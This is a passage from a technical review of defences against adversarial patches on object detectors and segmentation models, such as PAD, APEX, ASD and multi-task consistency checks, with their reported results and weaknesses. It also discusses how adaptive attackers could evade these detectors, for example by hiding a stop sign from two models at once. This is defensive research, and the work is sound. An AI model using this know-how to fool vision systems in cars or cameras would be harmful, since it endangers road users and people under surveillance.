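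Both versions have a problem. With an inverted map, a blank wall looks suspicious, because it has no entropy and so shares no information with anything. Without the inversion, the map may just mark regions with a lot of detail. Suppose two unrelated windows of 16×16 pixels each contain all 256 grey levels once, so that no pair of levels occurs twice. Each window has 8 bits of entropy, and so do the pairs, so the formula gives 8 + 8 − 8 = 8 bits, the largest possible value. The windows have too few pixels to show that they are unrelated, and the measure would behave much like Jedi's entropy.

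For image quality, PAD saves the picture again as a JPEG and measures how much each pixel changes:

$$D(x,y,Q) = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\big[f(x,y,i) - f_Q(x,y,i)\big]^2$$

Here $c$ is the number of colour channels, and $f$ and $f_Q$ are the pixel's values before and after compression at quality $Q$. JPEG represents each small block as a mixture of patterns, divides the strength of each pattern by a step size and rounds the result. With a step of 10, a strength of 37 becomes 4, which decodes to 40. Compressing the picture again with the same step leaves the 40 unchanged. But a strength of 37 in a pasted patch that has never been compressed changes by 3, so the patch stands out.

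PAD then turns the two maps into a mask:

1. It rescales both maps to the same range and averages them with equal weights.
2. It keeps the hottest 20% of pixels.
3. It removes small specks and thin bridges, and fills small holes.
4. It runs SAM on the image and keeps every segment with at least half of its area in the remaining hot region.
5. It turns those segments black.

Zimmer and colleagues also used SAM, but they treated the number of segments as the evidence of an attack. PAD uses SAM only to outline segments, then uses the heat map to identify the suspicious ones. It therefore depends on SAM separating the patch from what it is attached to. If SAM merges a printed square with the shirt behind it, the combined segment either falls below the 50% limit and stays in the image, or is blacked out along with much of the person.

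The second step keeps a fifth of the pixels in every image, even without an attack. Jing and colleagues rely on these pixels being scattered in clean images, so that the third step removes them. Keeping only a fifth of the pixels also limits the size of a patch, despite their claim that PAD has no such limit. Before hole filling, if SAM returns a patch as one segment and the patch covers more than 40% of the image, less than half of its area can be in the hot region.

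#### What PAD achieved

Jing and colleagues tested 11 patches on INRIA, using the same settings for every patch. Their results below are with Faster R-CNN as the protected model. The last two rows are averages over patches of the same kind.

| AP for people | No defence | LGS | SAC | Jedi | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch, 100×100 pixels | 3.8% | 96.1% | 96.2% | 94.2% | 96.3% |
| Printable patches (3) | 55.9% | 78.3% | 82.7% | 63.0% | 87.1% |
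| Naturalistic patches (6) | 65.2% | 70.4% | 66.4% | 67.5% | 83.5% |

All four defences work against plain noise, but only PAD helps much against the naturalistic patches. Even PAD found them less reliably than the AP suggests. Its masks covered at least half of the patch for 31% to 81% of naturalistic patches, depending on the design. SAC's masks covered that much for fewer than 2% of patches in five of the six designs.

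PAD's performance also depended on the photographs. T-SEA, an attack designed to transfer between object detectors, reduced AP to 17.05% on INRIA, and PAD raised it to 74.93%. On pictures of people from COCO, the same attack reduced AP to 10.56%, and PAD raised it only to 30.93%. This was twice as good as the next best defence but still left most of the people undetected.

The compression cue was more useful than mutual information in most of the digital tests. This may be partly because researchers make digital attacks by pasting a patch into a finished photograph, which creates the mismatch in quality that PAD looks for. When a camera photographs a printed patch, it records and compresses the patch and the scene together. Jing and colleagues expected the cue to be weaker for printed patches, and it was weaker in their tests on APRICOT. With Faster R-CNN, the attack success rate was 4.54%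 with the compression cue alone, 3.03% with mutual information alone and 2.27% with both. These rates fit 6, 4 and 3 successful attacks on 132 photographs, so the order could easily be due to chance.

SAC also let three attacks through on APRICOT. Jing and colleagues count the near tie in PAD's favour because SAC had trained on other APRICOT patches and PAD hadn't, but three photographs are too few to settle the comparison. They also photographed nine printed patches in five scenes and kept 1,100 pictures in which the attack worked relatively well. PAD did better than Jedi and SAC on these, and SAC's precision-recall curve was the same as with no defence.

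*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested PAD on high-resolution driving images, where it often missed the patch or found only a small part of it, and sometimes masked buildings behind pedestrians. After PAD processed the images, the attack success rate rose from 38.37% to 50.68% on one driving dataset but fell from 23.25% to 18.02% on INRIA.

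PAD's cleaning step may be part of the reason. Its filter grows with the image, and the last pass removes anything narrower than about 3/80 of the shorter side. This is 18 pixels in a 640×480 image and about 34 pixels in one whose shorter side is 900. A patch on a distant pedestrian can easily be narrower than that.

Jing and colleagues argue, without testing it, that an adaptive attacker would need a new patch for every scene because the patch would have to match its surroundings in both content and quality.

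### APEX

Wang, Ni and colleagues designed APEX (*Adversarial Patch EXterminator*, USENIX Security 2026) to fix PAD's trouble with small patches. APEX searches only the parts of the image where an object might be. To find them, it runs the protected object detector with the confidence threshold lowered to 0.1 and cuts out each box. They reason that a hiding attack pushes a person's confidence below the usual 0.5 but rarely to zero, and that the patch is on or near the person. A patch that is tiny in the full image takes up much more of the box.

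APEX then makes two heat maps of each box. For the first, it blurs the picture to weaken natural texture and computes mutual information between neighbouring windows. Wang and colleagues recognise the blank-wall problem, and so they weight the result by local entropy:

$$\text{heat} = I \cdot (1 + 0.5\,\tilde{H})$$

where $I$ is the average mutual information with the neighbouring windows and $\tilde{H}$ is the local entropy, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They too say that mutual information drops at a patch, yet the formula gives such a region less heat, and they mention no inversion either. The second map marks places where the direction or strength of edges changes abruptly, at three different scales. APEX averages the maps, keeps the hottest 15% of pixels, and accepts SAM segments with more than 70% of their area in the hot region. A separate network then repaints them.

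Wang and colleagues tested eight attacks on five object detectors. The results for YOLOv3 are typical:

| AP for people | No defence | PAD | APEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA (noisy) | 24.29% | 81.75% | 82.28% |
| AdvPatch (noisy) | 38.51% | 88.23% | 90.23% |
| TC-EGA (noisy) | 41.37% | 85.29% | 86.62% |
| GNAP (naturalistic) | 22.52% | 65.38% | 78.62% |
| DM-NAP (naturalistic) | 23.29% | 74.42% | 81.27% |
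| LAP (naturalistic) | 15.67% | 60.23% | 76.84% |
| Bulb (infrared) | 31.44% | 53.41% | 72.43% |
| QR Code (infrared) | 18.43% | 48.97% | 61.52% |

APEX is barely better than PAD on noisy patches and much better on the others. The infrared attacks use small bulbs or insulating clothing to fool thermal cameras, which record heat. They have little in common with the near-infrared patterns on traffic signs, so the results on these attacks aren't evidence that APEX would catch those patterns.

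In the physical tests, volunteers wore or held a printed AdvPatch. At three metres, the defence cut the attack success rate on YOLOv3 from 23.38% to 1.86%, while Jedi cut it to 2.08%, so the much newer method had almost no advantage on this patch.

Abstract paintings were a harder test of false positives, because their brushwork resembles many patches. Wang and colleagues put AdvPatch on 1,529 paintings of people. APEX reduced the attack success rate from 71.52% to 17.65%. However, its false-positive rate was 27.52%, and it often masked faces in mechanistic cubist paintings. A mural or a patterned dress in security camera footage could cause the same kind of error.

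The first step can also fail. If the object detector finds no box near a patch, APEX never examines that part of the image. With the threshold at 0.1, the detector found 97% of the people in INRIA but only 81% of those in COCO.

Wang and colleagues tested APEX against three adaptive attacks, and it restored AP to only slightly below its usual level. One attack was designed to remove the faint boxes, another to match the patch's colours to its surroundings, and the third to do both. None added a term aimed at the edge map, so an attacker who targets all of APEX might do better. APEX also takes about 7 to 9 seconds per image on one high-end graphics card, which is too slow for a moving car.

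### Contrast at several scales

LGS compares neighbouring pixels, so it can miss a pattern made of large, flat shapes. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* measures contrast at several scales at once. Its defence, ASD, uses a wavelet transform, which splits a picture into a coarse version and the details that the coarse version leaves out. For a block of four pixels with values $a$ and $b$ in the top row and $c$ and $d$ in the bottom row, the details are

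$$D^h = \tfrac{1}{2}(b+d-a-c), \quad D^v = \tfrac{1}{2}(c+d-a-b), \quad D^d = \tfrac{1}{2}(a+d-b-c)$$

and the coarse value is $\tfrac{1}{2}(a+b+c+d)$. ASD combines the three details into a strength, $\sqrt{(D^h)^2 + (D^v)^2 + (D^d)^2}$, averages it over neighbouring blocks, and flags values above 0.17. It then repeats this on the coarse version, with the threshold doubled each time because the coarse values also double.

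On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, a black-and-white checkerboard of single pixels has a strength of 1 in every block, so ASD flags it. If each square is two pixels wide, some blocks lie entirely inside one square and have no detail, but the next level detects the pattern. A checkerboard of two similar greys, 0.45 and 0.55, has a strength of 0.1, so ASD does not flag it.

ASD blurs the flagged regions before running the object detector. Blurring at one more level can catch larger patterns but can also blur the outline of a small person, so ASD runs the detector on four versions of the picture, from unaltered to blurred at three levels, and merges the boxes. With Faster R-CNN, this takes 56.8 milliseconds per image, compared with 22.5 without a defence.

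An attacker who knows the threshold can keep the patch's contrast low. To counter this, the paper pairs ASD with an object detector trained adversarially (AT) against faint changes to the whole image. The table gives AP for people under the strongest adaptive attack in each case. AdvTshirt is a patch on a moving shirt. AdvTexture and AdvCaT cover all the clothing, and AdvCaT uses camouflage colours.

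| Attack | No defence | ASD | AT | ASD with AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 36.99% | 58.78% | 55.46% | 88.00% |
| AdvTshirt | 8.93% | 60.16% | 9.59% | 62.04% |
| AdvTexture | 0.21% | 15.86% | 29.08% | 70.08% |
| AdvCaT | 0.32% | 4.71% | 39.59% | 54.64% |

When ASD is combined with an object detector trained on attacks, ASD provides nearly all the protection against the T-shirt patch. Against the clothing, ASD barely helps on its own, and the combination works far better than either part. The best results therefore depend on some training on attacks, although those attacks were faint changes rather than patches.

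ASD alone raised AP from 0.23% to 85.94% for AdvTexture and from 5.94% to 18.95% for AdvCaT in videos of people wearing the printed clothes. Both attacks were made without knowledge of the defence. Adversarial training alone reached 99.01% for AdvTexture and 100% for AdvCaT, so there was almost no room for ASD to improve AP further.

The paper's theoretical argument for the pairing has a gap. It proves that if no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the details at level $i$ can't change by more than $2^i \varepsilon$. It then concludes the converse, that a pattern with weak details must be a small change to the pixels, which adversarial training covers. The converse is false, since a plain white square on a black shirt has no detail except at its border but changes every pixel it covers as much as possible. In practice, the combination still kept AP at 92.71% against low-contrast patches,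 the only attack of this kind that the paper tested.

### Why "patch-agnostic" does not mean untuned

Jing et al. and Wang et al. both call their defences patch-agnostic, meaning that the defences need no examples of the patches they detect. This is true in that neither defence uses a network trained to recognise patches, but designers can fit a detector to known attacks without training a network.

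The most obvious way is through thresholds. *Saliuitl* (2025) criticises earlier defences for relying on fixed cut-offs for properties such as entropy or activation strength. ASD's threshold of 0.17 was the best of six values tested against AdvPatch, and the worst, 0.05, gave an AP of 71.21%. AdvPatch is therefore a seen attack for ASD, while AdvTshirt is much closer to an unseen one. AP hardly changed between 0.15 and 0.20, so ASD probably gained little from choosing 0.17.

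Wang and colleagues ran a larger search for APEX, comparing 625 combinations of four settings and choosing the one with the best F1-score and recall. They could only compute these scores from images with known patches. They don't say which attacks those images contained, so it is hard to tell which of the eight tests used unseen attacks. Recall stayed between 92% and 97% in their sensitivity analysis, but the F1-score varied from 0.617 to 0.826, mainly because some settings caused many more false positives.

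Window sizes also need to suit the patches and the pictures. Naseer and colleagues used 15-pixel blocks for LGS, whereas Jing and colleagues used 30-pixel blocks when they ran it on pictures of pedestrians. Jedi's default settings worked poorly in Jing and colleagues' tests, so they adjusted them for some patches, which gave Jedi help it wouldn't have against a new attack. They kept all of PAD's settings fixed, which is a fairer test, but they don't explain how they chose the values.

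The choice of cue may matter more than any of these numbers. Naseer and colleagues chose gradients after looking at LaVAN and the toaster patch, Tarchoun and colleagues plotted the entropy of published patches, and ASD's designers measured AdvPatch and AdvTexture before choosing a cue. A cue that had failed on those patches would not have become a defence. A list of parameters doesn't show this selection, and testing on held-out photographs or even held-out patches doesn't correct for it if the designers had already studied the same attack methods.

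A detector with a few settings chosen by hand still depends much less on particular patches than a network trained on tens of thousands of them, and PAD's results on naturalistic patches suggest that this helps. But a new kind of attack may need new settings. Wang and colleagues found that APEX worked better with more weight on the edge map for thermal images and less for colour images. An operator can only make that adjustment after learning what kind of attack to expect.

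## Can disagreement between predictions reveal a perturbation?

A detector can also compare the protected model's predictions with others, without relying on what a patch looks like. An attacker usually optimises a perturbation to fool one model on one view of a scene, so if the prediction changes with another view, another run or another model, the input may have been perturbed. Detectors based on this idea make no assumptions about edges or texture, so in principle they could catch a naturalistic patch as easily as a noisy one. But they fail if the attack causes the same wrong prediction in every case compared.

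### Comparing overlapping crops

The approach goes back to Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*. Semantic segmentation models label every pixel of a scene with a class such as road, car or pedestrian, and they rely on a pixel's surroundings to do so. Xiao and colleagues found that a perturbation made for a whole image is weaker when the model receives only part of it. Their detector works as follows:

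1. Pick a random crop of 512×512 pixels and a second one shifted by 32 to 64 pixels in each direction, so that they share 77% to 88% of their area.
2. Segment each crop separately.
3. Compare the labels in the shared area using mean IoU (mIoU), which averages IoU over the classes.
4. Repeat this for $K$ pairs of crops and average the results.
5. Raise an alarm if the average is below the lowest value found on a set of clean images.

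They tested it on two attacks that faintly change the whole image so that the model outputs a chosen picture, such as Hello Kitty, instead of the street. On Cityscapes, a collection of German street scenes, a single pair of crops gave an AUC of 92% to 97% against one of the attacks. With five or more pairs, the AUC was 100% against both.

Xiao and colleagues tested an adaptive attack that targeted the whole image and a fresh set of $K$ random crops at every step. The AUC stayed near 100% on Cityscapes and between 93% and 100% on a second driving dataset when the detector used 50 pairs. A simpler detector, which compared the image with a blurred copy, did much worse. The attacker can prepare for a known blur but can't know which crops a detector will draw. Adaptive attacks reduced the blur detector's AUC to 0% in several cases, which means that every attacked image looked more consistent than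 every clean one.

This randomness increases computing time for both the attacker and the defender. With 50 crops, the attacker has to run the model 51 times per step instead of once. The defender has to segment 100 crops, which contain as many pixels as 12.5 full Cityscapes images.

The method is now mainly of historical interest. Xiao and colleagues designed it for attacks on semantic segmentation, and later papers cite it as a forerunner but don't use it as a baseline, partly because it needs so much computation. Its results are weak evidence about patches. A crop covers only an eighth of a Cityscapes image, so most pairs of crops would miss a small patch, and the average could hide the few that disagreed. Two crops that both contain the whole patch might agree on the same wrong labels.

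### Measuring the model's uncertainty

*Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation* (Maag and Fischer, 2023) avoids the repeated runs. A segmentation model gives each pixel a probability for every class, and an attack may change how these probabilities are spread. Maag and Fischer measure this spread mainly with entropy, which they calculate over the classes rather than over grey levels as Jedi does. They scale it from 0, when the model is certain, to 1, when all classes are equally likely. The detector averages entropy and two similar measures over the image, and also uses the average probability of each class. With the 19 classes of Cityscapes, this gives 22 numbers per image.

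The simplest version of the detector puts a threshold on the mean entropy, and two others learn the normal range of the 22 numbers from clean images. A fourth uses cross-attack training, in which a classifier learns from clean images and images altered by one attack, and is then tested on different attacks. Maag and Fischer chose a very faint attack for training because they assumed that hard-to-detect examples would be more useful. Xu and colleagues suggested something similar about subtle patches when they tested PatchZero.

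The cross-attack detector reached 96.89% accuracy against an attack that removes pedestrians from the label map but leaves most other labels alone. It did worse against a strong attack that only tries to cause errors. That attack made the model label large areas wrongly but confidently, so the entropy was often low. Maag and Fischer tried one patch attack, which was much harder to detect on one segmentation model than on another. They attribute this to the patch having done less damage on the first model.

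*Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Maag, Resner and Fischer, 2024) later tested more attacks and five networks, but no patches. The average accuracy was 89.36%. Neither paper tests a detector on the attack it was trained on, so their results can't be used to measure how much accuracy is lost by training on a different attack. The nearest comparison is with detectors trained only on clean images. These did better than the cross-attack detectors on one network, DDRNet, where the training attack evidently had little in common with the others. The cross-attack classifier was clearly better on two transformer networks.

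The 89.36% accuracy is also optimistic, because Maag and colleagues report it at the best of 40 thresholds. Someone facing an unseen attack couldn't choose the threshold that way. Both papers assume that the attacker doesn't target the detector.

Localised perturbations are especially hard to detect when entropy is averaged over the whole image. Suppose the mean entropy of a clean image is 0.10, and a patch raises the entropy to 0.60 in 2% of the image. The mean rises only to 0.11, which could easily be within the normal range for clean images.

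Chua, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Detection of Uncertainty in Exceedance of Threshold (DUET)*, built a patch segmenter that estimates uncertainty separately for each pixel. Some of its weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers. They run it several times with different weights drawn from these distributions, and clear a pixel only if the upper end of its range of patch probabilities, after a correction for overconfidence, is below the threshold. If the runs disagree too much, the pixel counts as patch. DUET does learn from attacks, because its training images contain PGD patches. On patches from a different attack, Google Patch, an ordinary segmenter had a mIoU of 0.519 and the best version of DUET had 0.906. The ordinary segmenter barely beat an empty mask, which would score about 0.49 because the patches cover less than 2% of the image. However, another version of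 DUET that was almost as good on PGD patches scored only 0.555 on the new ones, and Chua and colleagues picked their best versions after seeing these results. They did not test an adaptive attack.

### Comparing two tasks

A car often runs several vision models on the same camera image, so a detector can compare their outputs with little extra computation. *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception* (Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues, 2022) compares semantic segmentation with depth estimation, which predicts how far away each pixel is. The edge of a car should appear in the image, the segmentation map and the depth map. The detector measures how well the edges match between each pair, and raises an alarm if at least two of the three matches are unusually poor. It needs only clean images to set the thresholds.

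At a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector caught 71% of PGD attacks of strength 8 (on a pixel scale of 0 to 255) on the KITTI driving dataset. It caught only 31% at strength 4, where the attack could still do considerable damage. It also flagged 96% of images with random noise of strength 8, so a poor camera image could cause false alarms. Klingner and colleagues expected the detector to be weaker on local perturbations because it compares edges over the whole image, and they suggested applying it to smaller regions.

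Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, set out to remove this limitation. They compare object detection with instance segmentation, which outlines each object separately and also gives it a label. A box and an outlined object match if they have the same label and overlap with an IoU above a limit such as 50%. If there are $m$ matches, $N_{\text{det}}$ objects from the object detector and $N_{\text{seg}}$ from the segmentation model, the consistency score is

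$$C = \frac{2\, C_{\text{det}}\, C_{\text{seg}}}{C_{\text{det}} + C_{\text{seg}}} = \frac{2m}{N_{\text{det}} + N_{\text{seg}}}, \qquad C_{\text{det}} = \frac{m}{N_{\text{det}}}, \quad C_{\text{seg}} = \frac{m}{N_{\text{seg}}}$$

This is the F1-score that one model would get if the other model's output were the truth. A low score raises an alarm.

One study tested all 30 pairings of six object detectors and five segmentation models on 1,000 driving images. It attacked one model in each pair using PGD over the whole image, changing each pixel value by up to 16 out of 255. The AUC for detecting the attack was above 85% for every pairing and above 95% for most, with a maximum of 99.9%.

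Surprisingly, the best pairs were models with similar designs. An attack on one object detector, a version of Faster R-CNN, also reduced the mAP of a closely related segmentation model from 19.8% to 1.5%. But the two models' false detections differed in number, size and label, so their outputs rarely matched. Models with different designs were less affected by attacks on each other, but they also agreed less on clean images, which makes an attack harder to distinguish from ordinary disagreement. Chen and colleagues recommend similar models because of these results, so PGD counts as a seen attack for the choice of models.

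### What one altered object does to the score

Chen and colleagues argue that their detector works wherever the perturbation is, as long as it makes the outputs inconsistent. But one inconsistent object may not lower the score enough to raise an alarm. Suppose a street contains ten objects and both models find all of them when there is no attack:

| Effect of the attack | Boxes | Outlined objects | Matches | Score |
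|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Hides one object from the object detector | 9 | 10 | 9 | 0.95 |
| Changes one label in the object detector | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0.90 |
| Hides five objects from the object detector | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0.67 |
| Adds 30 false boxes | 40 | 10 | 10 | 0.40 |
| Hides the same object from both models | 9 | 9 | 9 | 1.00 |

For one pair of models, the average score on clean images was 0.91. In the ten-object example, a patch that hides one stop sign from the object detector would leave the score above that average. Chen and colleagues say that a threshold of 0.75 would already cause false alarms with one of their object detectors. At that threshold, an attack could still hide four of the ten objects without raising an alarm. The whole-image attack is much easier to catch because it fills the output with false objects.

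Checking each object separately would avoid this dilution, but a clean score of 0.91 means roughly one object in eleven has no match even without an attack. Raising an alarm for each one would cause false alarms in many busy scenes. A system could instead check only the most important objects, such as traffic signs, or wait until the disagreement has lasted several frames, but Chen and colleagues tried neither approach.

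The infrared patterns from Zimmer and colleagues might not lower the score at all. They make a classifier misread a sign. If the car runs that classifier separately from the two models, both models can correctly report a traffic sign while the classifier reads the wrong speed limit.

### The printed stop sign

Chen and colleagues also ran a physical test. They used the existing ShapeShifter attack to design a stop sign that fools an object detector, printed it, and drove a test car towards it from 50 metres away. At 25 and 20 metres, the object detector missed the sign but the segmentation model still found it. The consistency detector, running on the car's processor, logged an alert.

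This shows that two models can disagree about a real printed attack, but it is only a demonstration. Chen and colleagues don't give the number of runs, the share of frames that raised an alert, or the number of false alarms on ordinary signs. They also optimised the sign against the object detector alone. The score would also work better on a quiet road. If the stop sign is the only object in view and one model misses it, the score drops to zero, but on a busy street it would barely change.

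### Attacking both models together

An attacker who knows about the comparison can target both models. In their joint attack, Chen and colleagues maximise the sum of the two models' losses. In their adaptive attack, they also reward agreement:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} + (1-\beta)\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{det}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{seg}})$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$ measures how similar the two models' candidate objects are before the models discard duplicates, and $\beta$ sets the importance of agreement.

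| Target of the attack | Consistency score | mAP, object detector | mAP, segmentation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 29.8% | 19.8% |
| Object detector only | 0.10 | 0.04% | 7.1% |
| Segmentation model only | 0.06 | 18.2% | 0.01% |
| Both models (joint attack) | 0.34 | 0.12% | 0.37% |
| Both models and their agreement (adaptive attack) | 0.52 | 1.2% | 2.7% |

The joint attack disables both models almost completely, so targeting two models instead of one reduces the damage very little. Making the models agree is harder. With $\beta$ at 0.995, the detector's AUC was still 0.95. The mAP values in the table correspond to a pair with different designs, so they don't show how the pairs with an AUC of 0.999 would fare.

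The adaptive attack was probably far from the best available. It raised the consistency score from 0.34 to 0.52 while keeping both mAPs below 3%, which is much more damage than most attackers need. Someone who only wants a stop sign to disappear could leave the predictions for everything else correct, and those would match. The two models would also agree on the sign if both missed it, as in the last row of the ten-object example. Chen and colleagues didn't test this attack, though they say that their loss function could be improved and that they plan more work on consistent joint attacks.

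Combining the objectives in a weighted sum may also have weakened the attack. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) instead uses steps that each target either the classifier or the detector. Four detectors for image classifiers caught none of the attacks made with this method, and the classifiers' accuracy fell to 0%.

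The edge-based detector was more robust to the same method. On KITTI at strength 8, it caught 62% of these attacks, compared with 71% for ordinary PGD, and on Cityscapes it caught all of them. Klingner and colleagues also attacked both tasks while rewarding matching edges, and the detector caught 77% of these attacks on KITTI, slightly more than without the reward. They conclude that damaging the predictions conflicts with keeping the edges consistent. That is plausible, but since the reward didn't improve consistency at all, the optimisation may instead have worked poorly.

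### Is it harder to fool two models than one?

Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, give a mathematical reason to think so. Each task has a gradient, the direction in which changing the pixels increases that task's loss fastest. If the gradients of different tasks point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel when the attacker adds them up. In the simple case where every pair of tasks has the same correlation $\rho$ between gradients, their result for $M$ tasks becomes

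$$\text{vulnerability} \propto \sqrt{\frac{1 + (M-1)\rho}{M}}$$

where vulnerability is how much a small perturbation can raise the average loss. For two unrelated tasks it is 0.71 times that of a single task, so the attacker needs a perturbation about 1.4 times as strong for the same effect. At a correlation of 0.8, the attacker needs only about 5% more strength. Adding tasks can't push the vulnerability below $\sqrt{\rho}$, so a large number of similar tasks gives little protection.

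This result holds only if the perturbation is small enough for the loss to change roughly linearly. A patch can change its pixels by any amount, so we can't use the formula to work out how much harder it is to make a patch that fools two models. The formula also covers only the average loss, but to evade a consistency detector, the attacker must make the models wrong in the same way. How much harder this makes the attack depends on the wrong answer the attacker wants. It is difficult to make the predictions on dozens of random crops show matching parts of Hello Kitty, or to make two models detect the same nonexistent cars. Getting two models to miss the same sign may be much easier, because they only have to detect nothing there.

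Evidence on transfer between models is mixed. Xiao and colleagues found that their perturbations rarely worked on a second segmentation model, even one with the same design but different starting weights. However, they had optimised each perturbation to produce a particular label map on one model. *OmniPatch* (2026) describes a single patch that works on both transformer and convolutional segmentation models, so an attacker who optimises for several models can sometimes fool them all.

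Comparing predictions is hardest to evade when the models rely on different features, the detector chooses its views at random, and the attacker must produce a complicated wrong answer. The attacker also needs access to every model, or good substitutes, and has to compute a gradient for each one at every step. With two models, that roughly doubles the computing time, which matters little to someone who prints the patch once and uses it many times. Fooling both models might also require a larger patch, which people would notice more easily, but none of these studies measured how much larger.

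## Do these detectors catch attacks they were not tuned on?

Whether a detector catches an unseen attack depends on what is new about the attack. At least four things can be new:

- the pattern, when an attacker runs a known method again or aims it at another object detector
- the method, when the patch comes from a different objective, optimiser or generative model
- the shape or size, including how large a familiar patch looks in the picture
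- the physical medium, such as print instead of pasted pixels, or light instead of print

Papers use "unseen" for all of these, but a detector can handle one and fail on another. Zimmer and colleagues did not test their segment counter on any of them, so the evidence comes from other detectors, mostly tested on patches that hide people.

### New patterns from a known method

A new pattern should be the easiest kind of unseen attack to detect. *The Unseen Adversaries* tests this with classifiers that label a whole image as clean or attacked, without locating the patch. A pretrained network extracts features from each image, and a simpler classifier learns to tell clean images from attacked ones. The ten patches come from one published collection and were all optimised against the same three image classifiers. Each experiment trains on clean images and a single patch, then tests on the other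 nine.

On the training patch, the best combination of network and classifier was 99.3% accurate on COCO and 99.0% on ImageNet. On the nine new patches, the best combination was 79.9% accurate on COCO and 76.9% on ImageNet, where guessing would be about 50% accurate.

The combination of features and classifier that was most accurate on the training patch was not the most accurate on new patches. With the same linear classifier on COCO, features from VGG16 (a convolutional network) gave about 98% accuracy on the training patch and 71% on new ones. Features from a vision transformer gave 97% and 80%.

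Accuracy on new patches also depended on which patch the classifier had trained on. With the transformer, it ranged from 73% to 86% on COCO. Adding ordinary image noise, which was absent from training, lowered accuracy by another 5 to 6 points on new patches but only 2 to 3 on patches seen in training. Standard ways of varying the training images changed accuracy by two points at most. Training on one patch is an extreme case, and a detector trained on dozens should do better.

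Feng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Fight Fire with Fire*, tested SAC in a similar way. They retrained its segmenter on patches from two methods, AdvPatch and TC-EGA, which makes repeating textures for clothing. They then counted an image as detected if SAC raised an alarm. Their results cover several kinds of novelty:

| Attack on SAC | Attacked images | F1-score |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch against YOLOv8, familiar patch | 819 | 0.996 |
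| AdvPatch against YOLOv8, new patch for each image | 100 | 0.347 |
| AdvPatch against YOLOv2, pasted | 1,242 | 0.952 |
| AdvPatch against YOLOv2, printed | 280 | 0.000 |
| Naturalistic patch against YOLOv2, pasted | 587 | 0.030 |
| All attacks classed as known | 3,405 | 0.828 |
| All attacks classed as unknown | 5,355 | 0.037 |
| All attacks | 8,760 | 0.445 |

The first two rows differ only in the pattern. SAC caught almost every image with the familiar patch, but its F1-score of 0.347 on new patches means it caught only about 21 of those 100 images. LGS, which learns nothing from attacks, did much better on the new patches (0.923) than on the familiar one (0.493), so the new patches weren't inherently harder to find.

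Some of the attacks classed as unknown may also belong here. Feng and colleagues classed TC-EGA patches against Faster R-CNN as known attacks and TC-EGA patches against YOLO models as unknown. SAC's F1-score on the YOLO patches was between 0 and 0.27. If they trained a single segmenter on both methods, SAC failed on a method it had been trained on when the patches targeted a different object detector.

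However, this test may be unfair to SAC. Feng and colleagues don't say how many images they used to retrain it. They built their own defence from at most 120 attacked images per object detector, whereas Liu and colleagues made 110,000 for SAC. A segmenter trained on a few hundred images of a few patches is unlikely to learn to detect anything except those patches.

### New attack methods

Zheng and colleagues built a much larger test. They chose 1,000 photographs of people from INRIA and COCO, resized or padded them to 416×416 pixels, and pasted a patch onto every person. Running eight attacks against each of 11 object detectors gave 88 patches, and five other attacks, made for only one or two object detectors, gave six more. The 94 patches produced 94,000 images. One of the 13 attacks makes object detectors report people who aren't there, so for that one they used photographs without people.

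The 13 attacks represent only ten methods, because three are versions of T-SEA with different optimisers and two are versions of the method behind TC-EGA. The collection is still far more varied than its predecessors, GAP (25 patches) and APRICOT (60).

Zheng and colleagues ran 11 defences on these images, nine empirical and two with mathematical guarantees that hold under strict assumptions. To make the comparison fair, they used the same methods to fill the regions that the empirical defences found, even for defences such as LGS and Ad-YOLO that normally do something else. The comparison therefore mostly measures how well the defences find the patch. Except in separate adaptive tests, the attacks were not designed to get past the defence.

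For each defence, the table gives the AP for people and then the pooled IoU of the defence's masks, both in per cent. GNAP and DM-NAP are the two naturalistic methods.

| Attack | AP without defence | SAC | Ad-YOLO | NAPGuard | PAD | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 36.57 | 48.79 / 21.22 | 56.30 / 22.39 | 79.21 / 77.18 | 73.55 / 23.88 | 68.03 / 18.05 |
| AdvPatch | 33.89 | 52.37 / 20.92 | 57.34 / 17.85 | 74.36 / 65.18 | 68.36 / 21.35 | 72.32 / 20.80 |
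| TC-EGA | 44.41 | 58.75 / 31.84 | 64.32 / 35.90 | 68.20 / 49.23 | 72.78 / 21.38 | 80.16 / 43.79 |
| GNAP | 73.48 | 73.47 / 0.07 | 75.48 / 4.61 | 81.26 / 10.59 | 83.15 / 25.45 | 80.50 / 38.86 |
| DM-NAP | 71.23 | 71.42 / 1.32 | 72.16 / 1.84 | 74.01 / 35.01 | 84.59 / 18.60 | 81.32 / 13.04 |

AP alone exaggerates how much less the defences do against naturalistic patches. These patches are weak attacks that leave AP above 70% without any defence, so there is little to recover. On clean images, AP averaged about 93% across the object detectors. Relative to that average, the noisy T-SEA patch lowers AP by 56 points and the naturalistic DM-NAP patch by only 21. PAD recovers 37 points (66% of the loss) under T-SEA and 13 points (62%) under DM-NAP, so the naturalistic patch was hardly harder for PAD than the noisy one.

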